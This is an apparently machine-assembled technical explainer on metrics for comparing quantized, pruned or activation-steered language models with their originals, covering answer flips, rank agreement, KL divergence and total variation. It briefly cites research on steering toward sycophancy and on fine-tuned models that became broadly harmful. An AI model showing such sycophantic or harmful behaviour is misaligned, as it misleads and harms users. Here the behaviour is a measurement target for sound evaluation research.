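# Rank-based and distributional metrics for judging interventions on language models

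## From internal change to output: logits, probabilities and generated tokens

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. People often alter these models after training. They store the weights (the numbers learned in training) at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller chip, delete some of its parts, or push its activations (its internal signals) in a chosen direction to change its behaviour. An intervention is any deliberate change to a model's weights, activations or decoding, and one judges it by comparing the altered model with the original. Rank-based metrics compare the order of the candidates, such as whether the same one still comes first, while distributional metrics measure how far the probabilities have moved. The two kinds of metric can lead to opposite conclusions about the same intervention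 because of the steps between the inside of the model and the words that come out.

### From text to logits

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary, the fixed list of possible tokens, usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from earlier positions into each vector, and a small network (an MLP) then transforms each vector separately. The final vector at the last position, the hidden state *h*, therefore depends on the whole preceding text.

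One more multiplication turns *h* into scores. The model holds an output matrix *W* with one row per vocabulary token, and computes

$$z = Wh + b$$

where *b* is a learned offset. The result *z* has one entry per token. These raw scores are the logits. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer-service model with a hidden state of just two numbers, (1.0, 0.5), and a vocabulary of four actions. The row for "look up the order" is (2.0, 1.0), so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three come to 1.35 for "escalate the case", 1.0 for "ask for clarification" and −1.0 for "deny the request".

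### From logits to probabilities

Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into the next-token distribution:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature, a positive number that the user sets. With the toy logits, Hydari and Iqbal's calculation gives:

| Action | Logit | Probability at *T* = 0.5 | at *T* = 1.0 | at *T* = 2.0 |
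|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Clarify | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The ratio of *p*ᵢ to *p*ⱼ is exp((*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ)/*T*). The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability at any temperature, so changing the temperature makes the probabilities more or less even but never reorders the tokens. This makes temperature the simplest example of a rank-preserving change. Raising it from 0.5 to 2.0 cuts the probability of "look up" by nearly half, but "look up" stays in first place.

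### From probabilities to text

The model's computation ends with the distribution, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in the toy case it returns "look up" at every temperature. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities. The decoder lays the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1, and takes the token whose segment contains that number. At temperature 1.0, sampling returns something other than "look up" about 36% of the time. As the temperature falls towards zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

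Both have known faults. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, compared decoding methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Beam search, a relative of greedy decoding that looks for a highly probable continuation several tokens long, got stuck in repetitive loops. Sampling from the full distribution drifted into incoherence. They blamed the tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together hold enough probability to derail a text. Their remedy was nucleus or top-p sampling. The decoder ranks the tokens, keeps the smallest leading group whose probabilities sum to at least *p*, sets the rest to zero, rescales what remains to sum to one, and samples from that. (The older top-k method keeps a fixed number of tokens instead.)

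Top-p depends on the size of the probabilities as well as their order. In the table above, with a cutoff of 0.95, the first two actions sum to 0.956 at temperature 0.5, so the decoder keeps only those. At 1.0 it keeps three. The ranking is the same at 2.0, but the first three sum to only 0.92, so the decoder can also produce "deny the request", which the cutoff excluded at the lower temperatures.

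After choosing each token, the decoder appends it to the text and the model runs again, so a single different token changes the input to every later step. Hydari and Iqbal point out that in an agent, a model that calls tools and acts on the results, a different token can lead to a different search query or refund decision.

Greedy decoding is repeatable only if the weights, the prompt and the numerical conditions all stay the same, and it is easy to overlook the numerical conditions. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran six small models in a common 8-bit format and changed only which questions shared a batch. Depending on the model, the number of answers that changed was 57% to 119% of the number that had changed when moving from 16 bits to 8. An evaluator who does not keep the batches fixed may attribute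 such differences to the intervention.

### What quantization, pruning and steering do

Quantization saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. At 16 bits, the 175 billion parameters of OpenAI's GPT-3 take up 326 gigabytes. A 16-bit weight can take about 65,000 values and a 4-bit weight only 16, so each weight has to be rounded to a nearby value on the 4-bit grid. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the standard methods. For each layer with weights *W* and typical inputs *X*, it looks for grid weights *Ŵ* that minimize the squared difference between *WX* and *ŴX*. It rounds the weights in sequence, adjusting the remaining ones after each step to compensate for the error so far. This objective measures how closely the layer's original output is reproduced, not whether the model's answers are good. Some formats also round the activations, the intermediate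 values a model computes as it runs.

Pruning deletes parts of a model. Like quantization, it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour while using less memory and computing time. Methods such as Wanda and SparseGPT zero out the individual weights that seem to matter least, while others remove whole layers. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which removing eight MLP layers cut Mistral-7B from 7.1 billion parameters to 5.7 billion.

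As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes it, activation steering shifts the hidden state at some layer along a chosen direction while the model runs, and the remaining layers turn the shifted state into a new next-token distribution. The weights do not change. The hidden state *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the steering vector and α sets the strength and sign of the shift. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, obtained *v* by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite, such as "Hate" from "Love". Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged such differences over many pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same two-option question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that displayed a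 behaviour such as sycophancy, and the other ended with the letter of the alternative answer.

Compression (quantization and pruning) is meant to imitate the original model, so a perfect quantizer would leave every probability unchanged. A steering vector is meant to change the model in one respect and leave it the same in all others, and an evaluation has to check both. Turner and colleagues did so with a vector for the topic of weddings. The steered model predicted sentences about weddings better than before, and its predictions of unrelated sentences were barely worse. For a compressed model, any distance from the original can be treated as error, at least to begin with. For a steered model, some of the distance is the intended effect and some is side effect, and a single total does not separate them.

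### Three settings for measurement

Under teacher forcing, an evaluator runs the original and altered models over the same fixed text and records their next-token distributions at every position. The name comes from training, where a network receives the correct previous token at each step regardless of its own output. Because both models receive identical preceding tokens, a difference at one position cannot result from a difference at an earlier one. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) scored compressed models on natural text and on text the original model had generated greedily. Felicio describes compression damage in three stages: the distribution moves, some top tokens change, and those changes carry through the generated text into different answers. Teacher forcing measures the first two stages but not the third, because the altered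 model always receives the next token of the fixed text instead of its own choice, so a model that would fall into a loop after its first changed token may look almost intact.

The same method works on whole responses. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines models that fine-tuning has made broadly harmful. The study computes the average log-probability per token of an aligned and a misaligned response to the same prompt, then subtracts the aligned value from the misaligned one. If the difference rises after fine-tuning, the harmful response has become more likely per token relative to the harmless one. This does not mean that the model would write the harmful response, so the study also samples new answers and has a second model grade them.

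Option scoring turns a question into a contest between supplied answers. For a question *x* and an answer made up of tokens *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the score is

$$\ell = \sum_j \log P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1})$$

and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This is teacher forcing applied to each option in turn, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) makes explicit. It requires access to token probabilities. For closed models, whose logits the study could not obtain, it had to fall back on generated text.

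*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes the main variants of multiple-choice scoring. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the scored options are the full answer texts. In the lettered format, the prompt also lists the answers, and the scored options are just "A", "B" and so on. Evaluators often divide a cloze score by the answer's length, since every extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities.

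The choice of scoring method can reverse a result. Abbas and colleagues quantized a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, to 4 bits and scored it on 2,000 items that each pair a correct answer with a hallucinated one. Quantization raised accuracy by 9.8 points under length-averaged cloze scoring, made no significant difference under summed cloze scoring (+0.8), and lowered accuracy by 13.6 points under lettered scoring. Small models often handle lettered questions badly, so the differences between scoring methods may well be smaller in large models.

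Option scoring leaves out any answer the model might have produced that is not on the list. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the letter with the highest first-token probability to the answer that instruction-tuned models wrote, and found a large mismatch between the two. Picking an option is also easier than writing an answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on the answer choices alone, without the questions. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among the ten options would give 10%.

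In open generation, the model gets no answer options and writes its answer token by token, which then has to be graded. Of the three settings, this is the closest to ordinary use and the only one in which early errors can lead to later ones. That can matter a great deal. When He and colleagues removed eight attention layers from Mistral-7B, its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU went from 62.1 to 62.0, while its score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that require a written solution, fell from 48.4 to 36.2.

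Open generation omits the probabilities of tokens the decoder did not choose. Its results also depend on the decoder. Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, while sampling gives a range of answers and requires repeated draws. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used greedy decoding for its steering experiments so that any difference between outputs would be due to α alone. This is a sensible control, but it hides any shift in probability that does not change the top token.

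The grader adds its own errors. Abbas and colleagues tested a keyword detector for refusals against human labels, and it caught a third of the refusals. Their sample deliberately included cases that the detector was known to miss, such as refusals typed with a curly apostrophe. Outside those cases, it caught only 60%.

### Same first choice, different text

Suppose two models have the same first choice at every step, but one gives it a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.40. Under greedy decoding, they write identical text. Under sampling, the first model has about a 60% chance of producing ten first choices in a row (0.95 to the tenth power), while the second has about one chance in 9,500. A count of changed top tokens under teacher forcing would be zero, and a multiple-choice test would give both models the same accuracy. A distributional metric would show that at least 0.55 of the probability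 had moved at every position.

Real interventions produce milder versions of this. Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026) found in *TempQuant* that 3-bit quantization of Qwen3-4B kept the original's top token at most positions and spread the remaining probability more widely. Yet developers usually recommend sampling a quantized model at the settings chosen for the original, which for the Qwen3 models are a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

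When does a change that preserves the ranking of tokens still alter the text a model generates, its calibration (the match between its stated probabilities and how often it is right), or its safety-related behaviour? All these comparisons also use the original model as the reference point, but the original may itself be wrong, overconfident or unsafe, in which case staying close to it may not be desirable.

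## Accuracy, top-1 agreement and rank

Reports on a compressed model usually give its accuracy, the share of test questions it gets right, alongside the original model's. On a multiple-choice test with option scoring, accuracy is a rank-based metric because a question counts as right if the correct option ranks first. The order of the other options and the size of the probabilities do not affect the score.

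### Accuracy and answer flips

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. After quantization, it gets 50 of those wrong and 50 of the other 300 right.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 650 | 50 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 250 |

Accuracy stays at 70%, but on 100 questions, 10% of the test, the answer has gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These are answer flips. With *L* losses and *G* gains among *N* questions,

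$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{G - L}{N}, \qquad \text{answer flip rate} = \frac{G + L}{N}$$

so equal losses and gains cancel in the accuracy and add up in the flip rate.

Losses and gains in correct answers can cancel almost completely in practice. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model from Cloudflare that picks one option from a fixed list. On 31,275 public questions, a 4-bit version got 436 wrong that the original got right and 430 right that the original got wrong, a net loss of six correct answers.

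A further 134 answers changed from one wrong option to another. Whether to count these depends on the purpose. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), who introduced flips as a metric for compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, left such changes out. They reasoned that users may not care which wrong answer they get, and that two models' free-form answers so rarely match word for word that nearly every wrong answer would count as changed. Including these changes would have raised the flip counts by 19% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, and by 43% on MMLU. For an evaluator measuring how closely the altered model matches the original, a switch between wrong answers is still a departure, so leaving it out makes the count too low.

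Perplexity, the other metric that compression papers usually report, has the same weakness. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual tokens of a text. Dutta and colleagues point out that quantization can make some tokens more likely and others less likely, and these changes can offset each other so that the average hardly moves.

### Flips after quantization and pruning

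Dutta and colleagues compared 16-bit chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, ranging from 6 to 70 billion parameters, to quantized versions of the same models. They used six quantization schemes, three at 8 bits and three at 4 bits. The seven tasks covered exam questions, commonsense reasoning and predicting the last word of a passage.

Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original model's in most combinations, and within about two in nearly all, but flips reached 13.6%. That maximum came from the 7B Llama model on MMLU, under an 8-bit scheme that rounds activations as well as weights. Accuracy also fell by 2.4 points in that case, so the change was not entirely hidden. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, a 4-bit scheme flipped 6.1% of the same model's answers without changing its accuracy. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations changed very little,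 with flips mostly under 1%.

Harder tests produced more flips. One 4-bit scheme flipped 6% to 11% of answers on MMLU, depending on the model, and 4% to 7% on PIQA. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5% at both 16 and 8 bits, but 12.4% of its answers flipped between the two.

The results for pruning were similar. Earlier work had found that deleting the last few layers of a model barely affects its benchmark accuracy. When Dutta and colleagues did this to the 13B Llama model, the number of flips on MMLU rose almost linearly with the number of deleted layers. When they pruned with Wanda, flips also rose steadily as the share of pruned weights grew, while accuracy barely changed.

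To check whether compression matters to people who use the model for writing or conversation, the researchers ran MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 grading the replies out of ten. The original Llama-2-70B-chat scored 7.43, and its six compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. The researchers also read the replies. When asked to begin a story with a particular sentence, the 4-bit model left the sentence out. When asked to convert phone ratings to letter grades, it gave an 8.2 a B and an 8.0 a B+.

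This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the flips. Two of the compressed versions of the 13B model scored about 0.3 points higher than the original on MT-Bench, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading. Noise of that size could also explain much of the 70B model's losses. The GPTQ 8-bit version flipped only 0.26% of the 70B model's MMLU answers, yet it too scored 0.2 points lower on MT-Bench. All six comparisons use the same score for the original, so if the original was graded too generously, every compressed version would look worse. Dutta and colleagues call their reading of the replies subjective, and describe flips as a warning of different behaviour that may or may not lead to visible harm.

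### Why gains and losses nearly balance

Compression corrects a surprisingly large number of mistakes. On a four-option test, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer that changes at random has only a one-in-three chance of becoming right. A model that is right most of the time also has more right answers to lose.

The explanation lies in the margin, the gap between the first and second choice. Rounding the weights disturbs the scores of all the options a little, and the answer changes only if the disturbance is larger than the margin. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, put this into a formula. They studied reward models, which give each of two responses a score and prefer the higher one. If the original margin is *m*, and quantization adds random noise with standard deviation σ to it, then

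$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a flip is 50% at a margin of zero, 16% at one σ, 2.3% at two and about 0.1% at three. In the 30 combinations of reward model and quantizer that they tested, 89% to 100% of the flips had margins below two σ. The formula somewhat overestimated the total number of flips in all 30. It did worse on chat models acting as judges, some of which flipped at margins where it predicts almost no flips.

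The 50% figure for near-ties also roughly holds in models that fill in several tokens of a passage at a time instead of strictly left to right. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports that, among choices with a margin below 0.1, 47% flipped in one such model and 51% in another.

Wrong answers change more often because models tend to be less sure of them. For Llama-2-70B-chat on MMLU, Dutta and colleagues measured an average margin of 0.76 in probability when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Their figures work out as follows for every 1,000 questions:

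| | Number | Changed | Became right | Became wrong, or a different wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originally right | 632 | 32 | – | 32 |
| Originally wrong | 368 | 49 | 24 | 24 |

(The counts are one question short because of rounding.) The model had far fewer wrong answers than right ones, but the wrong ones changed at more than twice the rate. About half of the wrong answers that changed became correct, whereas random switching would have corrected a third. Some options are likelier replacements than others, because a small disturbance can only promote an option that was already close to the top. A model that narrowly gets a question wrong often has the right answer in second place. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), which examines quantized agents that call tools, applies the same reasoning to the opposite case, where the nearest competitor is often a mistake the original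 model already made occasionally. It finds that quantization mostly makes such mistakes more frequent and seldom adds new kinds.

When a comparison has only two options, every wrong answer that changes becomes right, so gains can almost cancel losses. One of Shewale and colleagues' reward models, with a billion parameters, was right on about 2,639 of 2,985 comparisons. In one 4-bit format, it got 60 of those wrong (2%) but got right 59 of the 346 it had previously got wrong (17%).

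Losses and gains balance only when the noise is small. Stronger noise can also flip answers with wide margins, and most of those are right, so losses outnumber gains. A cruder 4-bit method applied to a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model produced 258 losses and 110 gains, and accuracy fell by five points. Larger models are less affected because their margins are wider relative to the noise. In one model family, 25% of comparisons had a margin below two σ in the 0.6B model, compared with 7% in the 8B model. This may also be why Dutta and colleagues generally saw fewer flips in larger models.

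### Correctness agreement from 8 bits to 2

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose a related metric, correctness agreement: the share of questions that both models get right. In the worked example it is 650 out of 1,000, or 65%. The original's accuracy minus the correctness agreement gives the losses, and the altered model's accuracy minus the agreement gives the gains. Hence

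$$\text{answer flip rate} = \text{Acc}_0 + \text{Acc}_q - 2\,\text{CA}$$

where Acc₀ and Acc*q* are the accuracies of the original and quantized models. They also prove how little accuracy alone settles. If both models score 70%, their correctness agreement can lie anywhere from 40% to 70%, which means a flip rate anywhere from 60% to zero.

Correctness agreement is easy to misread because questions that both models get wrong lower it. A perfect copy of a model with 70% accuracy has a correctness agreement of 70%. Rababah and colleagues misread their highest agreement, 68.2% for a 6-bit Mistral-7B on ARC, a set of school science questions, as a flip rate of 31.8%. The two models' accuracies were 80.8% and 71.0%, so the flip rate was 15.4%.

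Their experiment took four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through formats from 8 bits down to 2 and tested each version on three multiple-choice benchmarks. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B on ARC, with flip rates worked out from the formula above:

| Format | Accuracy | Correctness agreement | Answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1% | | |
| 8-bit | 62.8% | 57.3% | 22.3% |
| 4-bit (Q4_K) | 62.0% | 57.3% | 21.5% |
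| 3-bit | 60.4% | 55.2% | 24.1% |
| 2-bit | 54.2% | 50.2% | 27.9% |

Nearly all the change comes in the first step, from the original to 8 bits, with almost none from 8 bits to 4. This is hard to reconcile with the flip rates of 2% to 5% that Dutta and colleagues found on ARC for a common 8-bit scheme. Perplexity follows the same pattern here, rising from 8.2 to 10.2 at 8 bits and only to 10.5 at 4. Rounding to 8 bits even appears to raise the ARC accuracy of another model, Vicuna-7B, from 59% to 70%. A mismatch in how the original and quantized models were run or scored seems a likelier cause than rounding. If so, the flip rates against the original are probably much too high, but the comparisons among the quantized versions are still usable, and they suggest little change from 8 bits to 4 and a clear drop at 2.

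In another of their examples, Vicuna-7B was mostly guessing on Winogrande, where each question has two options. It scored 52% both before and after 6-bit quantization, with a correctness agreement of 29.4%, so the formula gives a flip rate of 45%. Two unrelated guessers who each scored 52% would differ on 50% of the questions. Because the model knew so few of the answers to begin with, the high flip rate cannot show that quantization destroyed a skill.

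### Flips without an intervention

Flips also occur when nobody has altered the model. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) make this point against Dutta and colleagues in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 25,000 benchmark questions, and repeating the same command flipped 1.3% of the answers. Changing the serving software, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU flipped 2.4% to 2.8%, although none of these changes should affect the result in exact arithmetic. Two 8-bit versions had nearly the same flip rate, 8.7% and 9.0%, but accuracy was unchanged in one and fell by 0.8 points in the other. Unlike the flip rate, the share of flips that were losses distinguished the two versions.

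The flip rate without any intervention varies with the setup. For Blagojevich and Sunderland's models, restarting one serving program changed no answers, while restarting another changed up to 0.9%. A 1% flip rate could therefore be a real effect in one setup and ordinary variation in another. An evaluator needs to run the original model twice to tell which it is.

Flips also limit how small an accuracy change a test can detect, because each one adds a random plus or minus to the difference. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard sample-size formula to quantization. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the smallest change a test can reliably detect is at most about

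$$2.8\sqrt{\rho/N}$$

where ρ is the answer flip rate. For the 1,000 questions with 10% flips, that is 2.8 percentage points. Detecting a half-point change at the same flip rate would take about 31,000 questions. So when a short benchmark shows "no significant loss" after quantization, the accuracy may still have fallen by a point or two.

### Ranking the whole vocabulary

A ranking is always over some set, and the choice of set can decide the result. Option scoring ranks perhaps four answer letters. A model generating text ranks its whole vocabulary, which may hold 150,000 tokens. Take a question with the correct answer B and the following made-up probabilities for the next token:

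| Token | Original | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| "B" | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| "C" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| "A" | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| "D" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| All others together | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Model P ranks B first among the four letters, as the original does, so there is no answer flip, but its top token over the whole vocabulary has changed from "The" to "B". Model Q's top token is still "The", but it now ranks C above B among the letters, so its answer has changed from right to wrong.

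The token flip rate is the share of positions in a text where the two models have different top tokens. Top-1 agreement is one minus that. Evaluators usually measure it under teacher forcing, over the full vocabulary. They can use any text because no answer key is needed. Felicio found that top-1 agreement closely follows total variation, a distributional metric. Top-1 agreement leaves out everything below first place. It also counts a swap between "big" and "large" the same as a swap between "yes" and "no", and does not show whether the new token is better or worse.

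Sometimes only one token matters, such as the answer to a factual question or a word that a steering vector should promote. The rank of that target token is one plus the number of tokens with a higher logit. In the table, "B" has rank 2 in the original, 1 in model P and 3 in model Q. To average over many prompts, evaluators often use the mean reciprocal rank, the mean of 1/rank. Targets at ranks 1, 2 and 10 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. Falling from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers a prompt's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while falling from 100 to 1,000 lowers it by 0.009, so the average mostly reflects the first few places. The meaning of a rank also depends on the set of tokens, since third place is poor among four letters but very high among 150,000 tokens. Neither rank nor reciprocal rank measures the target's probability, so a token in second place might have a probability of 0.49 or of 0.001.

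Top-k overlap is the number of tokens that appear in both models' top *k*, divided by *k*. A variant, the Jaccard index, divides by the number of distinct tokens in the two top-*k* sets combined. Both ignore the order of tokens within each set. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of AI search results, notes this limitation of the Jaccard index. The original and model P have the same top two tokens in opposite order, so their top-2 overlap is 1 even though their top tokens differ.

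Kendall's tau compares entire rankings. It is the number of item pairs that the two models order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. The five named tokens form ten pairs, and models P and Q each reverse one, so both score (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

*Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025), a study of graph patterns, notes two drawbacks of tau, which requires both rankings to contain the same items and counts every rank equally. When two models share a vocabulary, only the equal weighting is a problem, but a serious one. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has about 11 billion pairs. Swapping the top two tokens changes the model's first choice but reverses only one pair, so tau is still 1 to nine decimal places. Harmless reshuffling among thousands of tokens that the model would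 almost never produce can lower tau noticeably.

Rank-biased overlap, which researchers developed for comparing search results, gives the top places more weight. *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) describes its construction. At each depth *d*, one computes the agreement *A*ᵈ, which is the top-*d* overlap, and then takes a weighted average:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

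The parameter *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights shrink, and it has nothing to do with the cutoff in top-p sampling. At *p* = 0.5, first place carries half the total weight. If all the remaining tokens keep their order, the two altered models compare with the original as follows:

| Metric | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Same first choice among the letters | yes | no |
| Same top token in the vocabulary | no | yes |
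| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 0.5 |
| Kendall's tau, five named tokens | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rank-biased overlap, *p* = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The last row depends on *p*. With *p* = 0.9, the scores would be 0.90 and 0.955, so a rank-biased overlap score means little without *p*. The score can also depend on how the software handles ties. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) shows that breaking ties arbitrarily can shift the score substantially for search rankings. Language models also produce ties. A common 16-bit number format, bfloat16, stores values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so two leading tokens can easily have exactly the same logit.

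### Near-ties and confident choices

The case for rank metrics is mostly practical. "Four in a hundred answers changed" is easier to understand than a distance between probability distributions. Dutta and colleagues add that flips are as easy to compute as accuracy. An evaluator who has saved both models' graded answers can count flips without access to logits, so the metric can be used on closed models. Rank metrics also closely reflect a system's behavior. A model like Clef acts on its top option, so its decision changes whenever that option does.

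These metrics treat a near-tie and a confident choice alike. Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and "no" 0.49, and the altered model gives the reverse. That counts as a flip, although only 0.02 of the probability has moved. A fall from 0.95 to 0.40, as in the earlier example, does not count as a flip because the token is still the first choice.

Near-tie flips can be harmless even in large numbers. Shewale and colleagues had reward models choose the best of 64 candidate solutions to each of 1,000 math problems. Quantizing the reward models changed the chosen solution on 15% to 66% of the problems, depending on the model and the quantizer, but changed the final answer on only 3% to 10%, because most swaps were between solutions with the same answer.

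Reporting the original model's confidence alongside each flip answers part of the objection. In the 4-bit format that changed Clef the most, 79% of the changed answers were on the 18% of test questions where the original had given its top option a probability below 0.7. Where the original had been at least 90% confident, 28 of 19,233 answers changed. Those 28 deserve far more of an evaluator's attention than the hundreds of near-ties. But this method still misses cases where the first choice loses most of its lead and stays first, because they don't count as flips.

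## KL divergence, total variation and entropy

Distributional metrics change when the most likely token loses most of its lead, even if it still ranks first. Several are in common use, and they can give different answers about which of two interventions moved the model further. Below, *P* is the original model's next-token distribution, *Q* is the altered model's, and *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the probabilities they give to token *i*.

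### Definitions

Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between the two distributions:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Total variation runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn the distribution *P* into *Q*. It is also the largest change in the total probability of any set of tokens. It depends only on the size of each token's change in probability, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.49 adds as much as a fall from 0.01 to zero.

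KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, works with ratios instead:

$$\text{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. The order of the distributions matters because the log ratios are weighted by the first one. Evaluators of compressed models usually put the original model's distribution, *P*, first, which gives the forward KL, KL(*P* ‖ *Q*). The reverse KL is KL(*Q* ‖ *P*).

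Suppose there are only two tokens, and an intervention makes one of them nearly disappear, from 0.05 to 0.0001, or makes it appear, from 0.0001 to 0.05:

| Change in the token's probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.0001 | 0.262 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| 0.0001 to 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.262 | 0.050 |

In both rows the token's probability changes by a factor of 500, whose logarithm is 6.2. When the token is lost, the forward KL weights that logarithm by the token's original probability, 0.05. When the token is added, the weight is only 0.0001, and nearly all of the forward KL comes from the other token's small loss. Raising a token's probability to 0.05 and scaling the rest down proportionally adds no more than 0.051 nats to the forward KL, however rare the token was before. The reverse KL has no such limit, so it is better for detecting outputs that the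 original model almost never produced.

The forward KL is infinite if *Q* gives zero probability to a token that *P* can produce. A softmax over finite logits never gives exactly zero, so in exact arithmetic the KL between two full language-model distributions is finite. Zeros come from rounding or from a decoder that cuts off the tail. If top-p sampling removes the last token from (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) and rescales the rest, total variation is 0.05 and the reverse KL is 0.051, but the forward KL is infinite. For this reason, *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) uses only the reverse KL when it truncates attention weights, which also come from a softmax.

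Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with their average, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \parallel M) + \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \parallel M)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2 (0.693 nats, or 1 bit). In the truncation example it is 0.018 nats.

Pinsker's inequality connects KL to total variation:

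$$\text{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \parallel Q)}$$

A KL of 0.02 therefore means that at most 0.10 of the probability has moved. A small total variation does not guarantee a small KL, since the truncation example has a total variation of 0.05 and an infinite KL.

Entropy describes one distribution at a time:

$$H(P) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Its exponential can be read as an effective number of choices. The entropy change *H*(*Q*) − *H*(*P*) shows whether an intervention made the model's distribution more or less concentrated, but it is not a distance, because two very different distributions can have the same entropy.

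### Three worked cases

In case (a), a near-tie flips: (0.41, 0.40, 0.14, 0.05) becomes (0.40, 0.41, 0.14, 0.05). Only the first two tokens contribute to the KL:

$$0.41\log\frac{0.41}{0.40} + 0.40\log\frac{0.40}{0.41} = 0.010124 - 0.009877 = 0.000247$$

In case (b), the original distribution is (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) and the intervention raises the temperature to 2. This replaces each probability with its square root divided by the sum of the roots, 1.866, which gives about (0.379, 0.294, 0.208, 0.120). The order of the probabilities is unchanged. The four terms of the KL divergence are 0.1385, 0.0065, −0.0487 and −0.0437, which sum to 0.053.

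Case (c) swaps the first two probabilities of the same original, giving (0.30, 0.50, 0.15, 0.05). The KL is 0.2 × log(0.5/0.3) = 0.102.

| | (a) Near-tie flips | (b) Temperature 2 | (c) Top two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same top token | no | yes | no |
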